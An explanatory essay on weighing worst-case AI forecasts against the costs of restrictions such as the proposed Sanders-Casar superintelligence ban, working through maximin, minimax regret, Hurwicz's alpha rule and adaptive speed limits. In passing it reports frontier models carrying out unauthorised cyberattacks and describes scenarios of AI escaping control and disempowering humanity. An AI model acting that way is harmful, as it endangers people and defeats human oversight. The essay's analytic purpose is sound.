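# How decision-makers weigh worst-case AI forecasts against the costs of restricting AI development

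## What is being decided, and the terms used

A bill before the United States Congress would pause the training of AI systems above a set amount of computation until a new federal department has written safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). One supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks the "most likely outcome" of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Opponents of such limits argue that China would carry on alone. President Trump has also refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

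In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define artificial superintelligence as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and they also include systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody has built such a system. Whenever a government or company considers limiting AI, as with this bill, some people forecast a disaster that has never happened and others point to the costs of the limit. Experts' estimates of the chance of disaster differ by orders of magnitude, and the costs are uncertain too. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have each studied part of how people decide in that position, or how they should.

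### Restrictions

A restriction is any rule that slows, limits or forbids AI development. A government can impose one by law, and a company can impose one on itself. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

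Many AI rules are not restrictions. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists proposals in Congress, including mandatory incident reporting and transparency requirements, that would give developers more work but leave them free to train and release the models they choose. Independent testing becomes a restriction once a regulator can block a model that fails, a power that Amodei wants the government to have.

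A licence is official permission required before an activity can go ahead. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that, under the bill, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models. They would file their plans before development and wait for final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). By contrast, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard.

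A pause stops work until a set date or until some condition is met. Under the pause in the bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the new department had its full staff and its rules in place. A ban stops work permanently. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, but thinks a permanent and unilateral ban goes too far. A pause can also apply to the inputs to AI instead of the models. Sanders (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, proposed to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed safeguards.

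A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies to a model. It only determines who needs the licence or must obey the pause. The House version of the bill sets it at 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and has the new department's secretary adjust the figure every year. The measure is appealing because a developer knows the size of a training run beforehand but learns the finished model's abilities only by testing it. Its weakness is that the size of a training run only roughly indicates how dangerous the model is.

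The bill also bans AI systems of any size that have a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, argues that systems already in use have one such trait, the capacity to automate AI research, by the sponsors' own description. This is a critic's reading, and no court has interpreted the text, but it matters for estimating the bill's costs because banning products people already use costs far more than banning a hypothetical machine.

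A risk ceiling is the highest chance of catastrophe that a developer may run in a given period, say 1 in 10,000 per year. Amodei's proposed safety thresholds, which companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, are similar but need not be probabilities. Someone also has to decide where to set the ceiling. Representative Greg Casar, the bill's House sponsor, objects to voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance. He told reporters that this "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

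A release delay postpones the use of a finished model, either by the public or by its developer. Amodei suggests a possible delay of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build its successor.

### Worst-case forecasts

A worst-case forecast is a projection of the most severe outcome that its author thinks possible or plausible, with or without a probability. It is easily confused with other kinds of forecast. Suppose a hydrologist has to tell a town how high its river will rise next winter. She can give a central estimate, such as four metres, which the river is as likely as not to pass. She can give a full probability distribution, with the chance of the river passing each level, such as one in ten for six metres and one in a hundred for eight. Or she can describe a scenario, such as the failure of a dam upstream, and leave its probability open. Her worst-case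 forecast might be twelve metres, with the dam gone. The town can use the distribution and the price of concrete to work out how high a flood wall is worth building, whereas the worst case alone shows only how high the wall would have to be to keep everybody dry.

Participants in the AI debate use all of these and seldom label them. AP reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, which is a probability attached to a loosely described outcome. Senator Bernie Sanders, the bill's other sponsor, speaks of an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, which is a scenario without a probability. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", which describes both ends of a distribution without giving the chance of either. Scholz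 differs from the others in calling catastrophe the most likely outcome. If he is right, the worst case is also the central estimate, and anyone who believes him is weighing a probable disaster rather than a remote one.

A worst case is also rarely the worst thing that could happen. It is usually an outcome that planners have agreed is bad enough to plan for. A seismologist imagines a terrible earthquake and a meteorologist a terrible hurricane, but neither is likely to imagine both on the same day. Environmental engineers use the largest chemical release that could result from the failure of a single vessel or pipeline, though two could fail together. So a worst-case forecast always includes a judgement about which outcomes are plausible, and two careful forecasters with the same facts can judge this differently.

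### Costed alternatives

A costed alternative is a policy option whose costs and forgone benefits someone has estimated, so that it can be compared with other options. Continuing without any restriction is one of the options and needs the same estimates.

A restriction has several kinds of costs, some much easier to quantify than others. Compliance costs are easy to quantify, and analysts commonly express them in money. They include the salaries of the people who run the tests and write the filings, auditors' fees, and the cost of hardware that stands idle while an application is pending.

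Delayed benefits are harder to value. Casar himself talks with excitement about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and a pause that delays a cure by a year loses the good the cure would have done in that year. Economists can express part of this loss as lost output. The rest is lost lives, which they convert into money using the value of a statistical life, the amount policy analysts assign to preventing one expected death.

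The value of a statistical life is calculated from what people will pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in their own risk of dying. It is not a price on a particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $10 million. Analysts can use such a figure to compare the harm from a delayed cure, the benefit of averting a disaster and the cost of an audit in dollars.

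People rarely put a price on losing a lead over a rival. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". Amodei wants to slow down, but he shares some of the worry and rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". How much the loss would matter depends on what the rival does during the pause and what it would do with the lead afterwards. The loss could be very small if the rival accepted the same limit, which is why the bill's sponsors also want international agreements.

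Concentration of power is the drawback of restricting AI least likely to appear in a budget. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a column against the bill, accepts that the dangers deserve serious attention but objects that the remedy would give the federal government "extraordinary power" over the technology. The column's dollar figures, including a $9 billion annual loss at the Postal Service, don't measure what the restriction would cost. It cites them as evidence of how Washington manages complicated institutions, and more or less concedes that this evidence is weak.

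An analyst who counts only things with a market price will underestimate both the losses from restricting AI development and the danger of not restricting it, because some of those losses have no market price and neither does human extinction.

Some people doubt that anyone needs to work out the cost of an alternative before acting. The same disagreement runs through the history of the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a possible harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applied the principle to "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage, which requires considering what those measures cost. Stronger versions require no such comparison and place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Sanders's argument is closer to these versions. He compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where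 "you hit the brakes", as Tom's Guide quotes him. The comparison implies that the cost of a pause is negligible, which his opponents deny.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In the technical sense, a decision-maker faces risk when the probabilities are known. A casino can calculate the odds on a roulette wheel, and a motor insurer can estimate the odds of a crash from the records of millions of drivers. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". The comparison conveys the stakes, but Russian roulette is a case of risk, because anybody can work out the odds by counting the revolver's chambers. Experts disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe, so decisions about AI are made under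 deep uncertainty.

Forecasters disagree because they have no track record to consult. Nuclear reactors have run for many thousands of reactor-years with a handful of severe accidents, which gives at least a rough rate for disasters like Chernobyl. No superintelligent system has been built yet, so there is no similar rate for them. Even a long record wouldn't help much in estimating the risk of human extinction, because anyone alive to consult it would find that extinction had never happened.

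Forecasters can study smaller incidents, such as the unauthorised cyberattacks that frontier models have carried out. But to estimate the chance that AI ends civilisation, they must also estimate the chances that the systems' abilities keep growing, that a system that slips out of control then does great harm, and that people can't stop it. They have no body of past cases to check these estimates against, and disagreements at each step multiply. If one forecaster gives each of the three steps a 1 in 2 chance, given the step before, and another gives each a 1 in 100 chance, the first arrives at 1 in 8 and the second at 1 in a million.

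A gap that large between probability estimates can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 trillion and remove the whole danger to a world of 8 billion people, with a statistical life valued at $10 million. If the chance of everyone dying is 1 in 8, the restriction prevents a billion expected deaths, worth $10,000 trillion, which is many times the world's annual output. If the chance is 1 in a million, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths, worth $80 billion, which is over $900 billion less than the restriction would cost. This arithmetic is crude, and a value of life derived from small risks to individuals may not apply to the death of everyone at once. Better cost data would not fix the calculation, though, because the problem is the probability estimate.

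### What the evidence has to answer

Anyone who decides under these conditions settles three matters, whether or not they notice doing so:

1. How much weight does the worst case get? It can settle the decision alone, as it does under maximin (the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad), or count for nothing, or for something in between.
2. Does anyone set the costs of the restriction beside it?
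3. Does one forecast displace the others? A dominant forecast is a projection that gets so much attention that decision-makers give other projections little or none.

We can ask what decision-makers should do, given some rule, or what they have actually done, and no single kind of evidence answers both questions. Decision theory shows how much weight each rule gives the worst case, but not which rule a senator uses. Economic models put growth and lives into the same equation, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions. Cost estimates for particular limits cover only the cost side of the decision. Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments provide the probabilities and show how widely they vary, but not how an official will use them.

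Evidence about behaviour comes from experiments and from records of past decisions. Experiments are the best way to establish that a forecast caused a decision, because researchers can show people conflicting estimates, change one thing at a time and see whether their choices change. However, the participants are often laypeople, and their answers have no real consequences.

The record of past decisions involves real officials and real stakes, but the causes are hard to separate. Sanders says of Trump that "he's mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown", which is an opponent's guess at a motive, and historians often have little better evidence. It is just as hard to tell why a member of Congress votes for a pause. The member may fear extinction, or may be responding to the September poll, reported by AP, in which 64% of Americans thought that AI had been developing "too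 fast".

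## Decision theory: how much weight a worst case should get

Decision theorists have developed rules that give a worst-case forecast anywhere from no weight to full weight. The hypothetical example below uses made-up numbers to show how the rules differ.

A government can let AI developers proceed, impose moderate limits on them, or order a full pause. The world is either safe, meaning advanced AI causes no disaster even if unrestricted, or dangerous, meaning unrestricted AI causes one. The losses cover everything the government cares about, in arbitrary units.

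| Policy | Loss in a safe world | Loss in a dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 |
| Moderate limits | 50 | 600 |
| Full pause | 400 | 450 |

The pause loses 450 in a dangerous world because it costs 400 anyway and does not remove quite all of the danger.

### Expected loss, maximin and minimax regret

Let L(a, s) be the loss from policy a in world s, and let p be the probability that the world is dangerous. The expected loss of a policy is the average of its losses, weighted by how likely each world is:

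EL(a) = (1 − p) × L(a, safe) + p × L(a, dangerous)

Proceeding therefore has an expected loss of 1,000p, the limits 50 + 550p, and the pause 400 + 50p. Proceeding has the lowest expected loss when p is below 11.1%, the limits when p is between 11.1% and 70%, and the pause when p is above 70%. These thresholds are break-even probabilities, at which two policies have the same expected loss. Each equals the loss the stricter policy adds in a safe world, divided by the sum of that amount and the loss it prevents in a dangerous world. Compared with proceeding, the limits add 50 and prevent 400, so the break-even probability is 50 divided by 450, or 11.1%.

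The government doesn't need to know p exactly, only which side of the break-even point it is on. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends this kind of analysis for "bounded uncertainty", where officials can put bounds on an unknown but can say nothing more about it. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials can justify the rule without a more precise estimate, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

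Maximin makes no use of p. The government looks up the worst loss of each policy, which is the larger of its two entries in the table, and chooses the policy whose worst loss is smallest. (In a table of gains it would look for the largest minimum, which explains the name.)

Minimax regret also does without probabilities. The regret of a policy is the gap between its loss and the smallest loss that any policy would have produced in the same world:

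R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest L(b, s) over all policies b

The government finds each policy's largest regret and chooses the policy where that regret is smallest. The next table compares the three rules when the probability of danger is 5%.

| Policy | Expected loss at 5% | Worst loss | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | **50** | 1,000 | 0 | 550 | 550 |
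| Moderate limits | 77.5 | 600 | 50 | 150 | **150** |
| Full pause | 402.5 | **450** | 400 | 0 | 400 |

A government that minimises expected loss proceeds with AI development, one that minimises its largest regret imposes limits, and one that follows maximin pauses. All three agree about the losses and could also agree about the 5%, so two people who want different AI policies may still agree on the forecast.

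Adding an option that nobody wants can change what minimax regret recommends, although the rule looks like a sensible compromise here. Suppose the legislature rules out moderate limits, so that only proceeding and pausing remain. The largest regret is 550 for proceeding and 400 for pausing, so the government pauses. Then someone proposes a reckless crash programme that would gain 200 in a safe world and lose 2,000 in a dangerous one. In a safe world, the government would now regret not having chosen the programme, which raises the largest regret of pausing to 600 and leaves that of proceeding at 550. The government switches to proceeding, even though it would never choose the crash programme. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result.

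### The weight as a number

Real experts disagree about the probability of danger. Suppose the most optimistic credible expert puts it at 1%, the most pessimistic puts it at 80%, and the government has no good reason to trust one over the other.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed a rule for such cases in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he wanted a way to choose when the evidence is too sparse for any probabilities, and his rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, give the conditions for a version in which the decision-maker has a set of candidate probabilities and averages the best and worst expected values across the set. Written for losses, it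 is:

Score(a) = α × (highest expected loss in the range) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected loss in the range)

The government chooses the policy with the lowest score. Alpha (α) is the weight on the worst case, from 0 to 1. Some books use alpha for the weight on the best case instead, as the textbook chapter *Decision theory* does, so a reader who sees "an alpha of 0.8" has to check which case it weights.

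| Policy | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 80% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | 800 | 10 + 790α |
| Moderate limits | 55.5 | 490 | 55.5 + 434.5α |
| Full pause | 400.5 | 440 | 400.5 + 39.5α |

The government proceeds if alpha is below about 0.13, imposes limits if it is between about 0.13 and 0.87, and pauses if it is higher.

Because every policy in this table does worse in the dangerous world, choosing an alpha amounts to choosing a probability of danger between 1% and 80%, equal to 1% plus alpha times 79 percentage points. A government that gives the pessimist and the optimist equal weight acts as if the chance of danger were 40.5%. Even an alpha of 0.13, which gives the pessimist little weight, raises the working probability above 11.1%, the point at which the government would impose limits.

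The choice of experts therefore matters as much as the choice of alpha. If the government adds one forecaster whose estimate is 99%, the alpha at which it pauses falls from 0.87 to 0.70, even though nobody has become more cautious. Alpha affects the choice only when a break-even probability falls within the range of credible estimates. If every estimate lies between 1% and 10%, the government proceeds whatever its alpha, and if they all lie between 15% and 60%, it imposes limits.

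Hurwicz showed that anyone who accepts four modest-looking conditions must judge options by their best and worst outcomes alone. First, preferences must be consistent. Second, an option that does at least as well as another in every possible world can't rank below it. Third, it can't matter which world gets which outcome, since no world has a probability. Fourth, it can't matter how finely the decision-maker divides up the possibilities.

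There is a good reason for the last of these, as the problem with a simpler approach shows. The principle of insufficient reason treats all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. With one safe and one dangerous world, p is 50% and the government imposes limits. If an analyst instead lists one safe world and three dangerous ones, say one with rogue AI, one with engineered plagues and one with an automated war, p rises to 75% and the government pauses, even though only the length of the list has changed. Sunstein calls the principle "essentially arbitrary".

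Hurwicz's conditions avoid that problem but create another. Suppose there are two dangerous worlds and one safe one. One policy loses 1,000 in only one of the dangerous worlds, a second loses 1,000 in both, and neither loses anything elsewhere. The two policies have the same best and worst outcomes, so the conditions require the government to be indifferent between them, although the first is plainly better. The essay on his criterion concedes that the conditions "sail very close to inconsistency", and its writer, who likes the general approach, now finds the focus on extremes too restrictive. A reader commenting below the essay draws the natural conclusion that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the intermediate scenarios.

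### The case for maximin

At an alpha of 1 the decision-maker attends only to the most pessimistic probability in the range. Maximin goes further still, because it assumes the dangerous world outright. Few people would run their lives that way. Its defenders recommend it only in particular circumstances, which the political philosopher John Rawls described and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned into a version of the precautionary principle in 2006. Sunstein quotes both at length. Rawls gave three conditions:

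1. The decision-maker cannot assign probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The decision-maker cares little, if at all, for gains beyond what maximin secures.
3. The alternatives have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Gardiner illustrates them with a choice between two gambles. The first either pays $100 or gets you shot, the second either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist, and you have no idea of the odds. Almost everybody would take the second. He also requires that the threat be realistic, so that a decision-maker need not act on every disaster somebody can imagine. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because a person who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic evidently knows something about its probability.

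AI fits two of Rawls's conditions fairly well, since experts' estimates are far apart and extinction is hardly acceptable. The condition that the gains given up matter little is harder to meet. Gardiner thought climate change met it because cutting emissions, though expensive, was manageable for the world economy. Sunstein disagrees about climate, and he expects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Those who apply maximin to AI, as the legal scholar Matthew Tokson does, have to answer this objection. The gains matter in the invented table, where a pause in a safe world loses 400, two-fifths as much as the disaster.

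Sunstein's views have changed over time. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he proposed taking precautions against worst cases whenever catastrophe is possible. He based this on three observations: people sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future, and risk is different from uncertainty. The first two are reasons to calculate expected loss properly and act on it, while only the third is a reason to depart from it.

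By 2020, Sunstein had become harsher about the maximin rule. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off, but names four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that its expected value is large anyway. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support eliminating the worst case in those situations. The other two are deep uncertainty and fat-tailed risks, in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.

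A decision-maker can also have reason for caution when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, from risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse scenarios even when the odds are known. A risk-avoidant government that knows the chance of danger is 5% might weight it as if it were 15%, and would then impose limits instead of proceeding. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, the principle would still apply if better forecasting settled the odds, whereas a government that relied on ambiguity aversion alone would have to drop its extra caution once the experts agreed.

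Other philosophers doubt that any one formula is worth defending. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, points to the variety of precautionary practices in navigational systems. It claims that these practices match people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

### Objections to maximin

One objection to maximin is that where it is convincing, other rules lead to the same choice. If the loss from pausing in a safe world were 5 instead of 400, Rawls's condition about gains would more or less hold. A government following maximin would then pause, but so would one that minimises its largest regret, and so would one that minimises expected loss if it put the chance of danger above 0.9%. Maximin makes a difference only when precaution means giving up a lot, which is where the argument for it is weakest.

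Economists have objected for fifty years that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. Sunstein gives an example in which one option almost certainly brings great wealth but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome, while the other brings either a very bad outcome or one just short of terrible. A follower of maximin would choose the second. Sunstein thinks the objection fails under pure uncertainty because it assumes probabilities that nobody has. He concedes that it works when officials can bound the probability tightly, for example between 0.02% and 0.05%. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe span a much wider range, from 1% to 80%.

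A more damaging objection is that maximin ignores everything but the worst outcome. Suppose moderate limits lost 451 in a dangerous world instead of 600. The pause would then save a single unit in that world and lose 350 more in the safe one, and a follower of maximin would still pause. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what one gives up by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities. In the original table, moving from proceeding to limits improves the worst case by 400 and gives up 50 in the safe world, which looks worthwhile. Moving from limits to a pause improves the worst case by another 150 but gives up another 350, which doesn't. The comparison shows that officials can decline to guess the odds without adopting maximin. It doesn't prove that limits are right, since a high enough probability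 of danger would justify the pause.

Maximin also ignores best cases. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, Rowell (2020) contrasts catastrophes, which make people poorer and sicker, with "wonders", which make them wealthier and healthier. A strict follower of maximin must be indifferent between two policies with equally bad worst cases, even if one has a far better best case, which seems odd.

### When the restriction has its own catastrophe

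In the example so far, pausing causes large losses but never a disaster. Suppose instead that a rival power ignores the pause, builds advanced AI that works as its makers intend, and uses it to dominate everyone else. Amodei rejects a full pause because he fears this outcome. Including it changes one cell, raising the loss from pausing in a safe world from 400 to 1,000.

| Policy | Loss in a safe world | Loss in a dangerous world |
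|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 |
| Moderate limits | 50 | 600 |
| Full pause | **1,000** | 450 |

Maximin now ranks moderate limits first and the pause joint last, down from first. If the legislature offers only a pause or no restriction, maximin ranks neither above the other because their worst outcomes are equally bad. Changing either estimate by one unit would break the tie, but nobody can estimate such losses that precisely.

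Under the alpha rule, no amount of pessimism now leads to a pause. The pessimistic assumption for proceeding is still an 80% chance of danger, but for the pause it is now a 1% chance, because the pause does most harm when AI is safe. The pause's score is 560 + 434.5α, which exceeds the score of the limits by 504.5 whatever alpha is. Expected loss favors the pause only if the probability of danger is above 86.4%, which is higher than any expert's estimate in the example.

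People who call for putting "the most weight on the worst case" usually have one particular worst case in mind. This is Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all and is "literally paralyzing". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulation itself as a kind of technology, which reduces some risks but causes harms of its own.

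Weaker versions of the precautionary principle, like the Rio Declaration's, avoid this charge because they don't specify what to do. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI against the threat of extinction. Their premise is that experts disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it isn't zero. That may be enough to establish a duty to do something, but it isn't enough to choose between the policies in the table, because pausing also carries a nonzero risk that a rival wins, and proceeding has the lowest expected loss even when the chance of danger is 1%.

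### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman described a problem with using expected loss to assess catastrophes such as extreme climate change. His argument, which he called the dismal theorem, depends on how fast probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse.

Suppose a loss of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 100, and each tenfold larger loss is one-twentieth as likely as the one before. In this thin-tailed case, the losses contribute 10, 5, 2.5 and so on to the expected loss, for a total of 20. If each tenfold larger loss is instead one-fifth as likely, the tail is fat. The contributions are then 10, 20, 40 and so on, so the total grows without limit, and nearly all of it comes from outcomes that almost never happen.

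Weitzman argued that the second pattern, in which harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, can arise naturally. Scientists must estimate from limited data how widely outcomes may vary, and uncertainty about that spread makes extreme outcomes more probable. He combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that losing another dollar hurts more the poorer people are, without any upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more for people in the worst futures, though Weitzman did not take it literally. Putting a finite value on survival caps the harm, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows much about.

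William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only for particular combinations of tail and preferences. With a thinner tail, or a limit on how bad things can get, expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works. He also thought the conclusion was implausible as an account of what people want, because someone who accepted it would give up nearly everything to remove a minuscule chance of ruin, and people do not behave that way. He added that societies can learn and change course, so a climate catastrophe would require governments to keep their policies unchanged as the evidence of danger grew.

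This exchange carries over to AI only partly. If everyone alive dies, the loss is enormous but finite, at least on the usual ways of valuing lives, so the infinite sum doesn't arise. The result still depends on the cap, and there is still hope of correcting course unless an AI disaster would arrive too quickly for anyone to react.

Even finite losses can dominate a calculation if they are large enough. Raising the loss from proceeding in a dangerous world from 1,000 to 1,000,000, with the rest of the original table unchanged, lowers the break-even probability between proceeding and limits from 11.1% to about 1 in 20,000. At a loss of a billion, it is 1 in 20 million. Forecasters can't tell these probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so anyone who can imagine a larger disaster can justify the limits without new evidence. Opponents of limits can use the same method by assigning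 a 1 in 20 million chance that moderate limits lead to a permanent world dictatorship and giving that outcome a large enough loss.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some floor, which is one way to read Gardiner's demand for realistic threats. If the floor is applied to one hazard at a time, however, it can miss a substantial combined risk. A thousand separate hazards with a chance of 1 in 20,000 each add up to a chance of nearly 5% that at least one occurs. Maximin, by contrast, can demand too much when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 catastrophic hazards whose probabilities it cannot assign. If it followed maximin and paid whatever it took to eliminate each one, it would run out of money long before it had eliminated them all.

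### Waiting and learning

All the rules above assume that the government decides once, but it can often decide later, when it knows more. The benefit of keeping a choice open until then, called option value, can justify caution even without giving the worst case special weight.

In the original table, with a 5% chance of danger, a government that minimises expected loss proceeds and expects to lose 50. It might instead be able to wait a year, losing 20, while research reveals whether the world is safe or dangerous. If the world is safe, it then proceeds and loses nothing further. If the world is dangerous, it pauses and loses a further 450. The expected loss from waiting is 20 plus 5% of 450, or 42.5. Waiting is therefore better than proceeding, even though the government is no more pessimistic than before and a permanent pause would be a very bad choice.

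This result depends on irreversibility, because a government that could undo a decision to proceed at no cost would have no reason to wait. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) uses this reasoning to derive a precautionary principle for irreversible harms. Under that principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely such a harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to make a trade at a future date.

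But the research might reveal nothing, perhaps because developers can only find out whether powerful AI is dangerous by building somewhat more powerful AI. The year of waiting then adds a loss of 20 and leaves the government where it started, for a total expected loss of 70. If the government instead allows one small step forward and AI is dangerous, the step does 100 units of harm but reveals the danger in time for a pause. The expected loss is 5% of 550, or 27.5, which is lower than for any other course so far. In this case, option value is a reason to go ahead carefully.

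The small step is attractive only if the warning comes before the point of no return. If the step causes harm above 400, a year of informative research is better. If the harm exceeds 550, the step is worse than simply proceeding. So two people who accept the same theory and the same 5% estimate can disagree about a pause because one expects laboratories to learn from existing systems and the other expects the important lessons to come only from more capable ones.

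Restrictions can be irreversible too. A year's pause may permanently lose a lead over a rival, and a new government department is seldom easy to close. Those possibilities give the government a reason to delay restrictions. Sunstein quotes guidance to American agencies, in force until 2023, that they might defer a decision when data are lacking, and he warns that delay has drawbacks of its own. The guidance was about postponing regulation, whereas supporters of an AI pause want to postpone the technology. Advocates of either delay can appeal to option value, but they disagree about whether the regulation or the technology is harder to reverse.

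### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by doing in one model. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The technology is either good or bad, and both the firm and the regulator learn more about which it is as time passes and as the technology grows, but the firm may learn things that the regulator does not. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it captures more of the gains if the technology is good or because others bear more of the harm if it is bad.

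In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator can impose taxes or outright prohibitions on a firm, but doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. They look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows or wants. That policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may never exceed it.

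To set the speed limit, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. No policy can guarantee a better result than that path, because the firm might know nothing extra. The speed limit never does worse than that path. A firm under the limit can depart from the path only by going slower. If a firm that is more willing to take risks than society still prefers to slow down, it has learned something discouraging or sees value in waiting, and society would want it to slow down too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to carry through without having committed to it in advance.

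In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) correctly credits Koh and Sanguanmoo with showing that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee than an adaptive speed limit "across ways of learning about a technology's dangers". The worst case in the theorem concerns what the firm privately knows and wants, not how dangerous AI might be. The regulator starts from a single probability that the technology is bad and minimises expected loss in the ordinary way. A regulator who starts at 5% and one who starts at 80% can therefore both follow the theorem and set very different limits.

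Koh and Sanguanmoo had acknowledged some tension in this arrangement earlier, in a footnote to *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). Their regulator maximises expected utility over its own learning but considers the worst case over the firm's. Gan applies the worst case to the productivity of safety research, and his guarantees must hold at every level of it that the regulator cannot rule out. The terms "robust" and "worst-case" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unknown they refer to.

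The model can also include another argument for going slowly, that it gives people time to develop safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology turn good at some rate, which may be lower once the technology has reached a large scale, and the speed limit's guarantee still holds. They leave the level of the limit, and who should set and enforce it, to democratic debate. They also tentatively suggest that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any danger might begin only above a certain level of ability, in which case systems below that level would have a good record whether or not more capable ones turned out to be dangerous.

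### Which alpha?

Mathematics can show what follows from a given alpha, but it cannot determine which alpha a person should have. Ghirardato and colleagues do not recommend one, but work backwards from a person's choices. If those choices meet certain consistency conditions, and the person judges every option only by the range of its possible expected values, then some set of probabilities and some alpha describe the person's behaviour. Neither the set nor the alpha has to be reasonable. They stress that the set has no objective meaning and that two people can perceive different amounts of uncertainty in the same problem.

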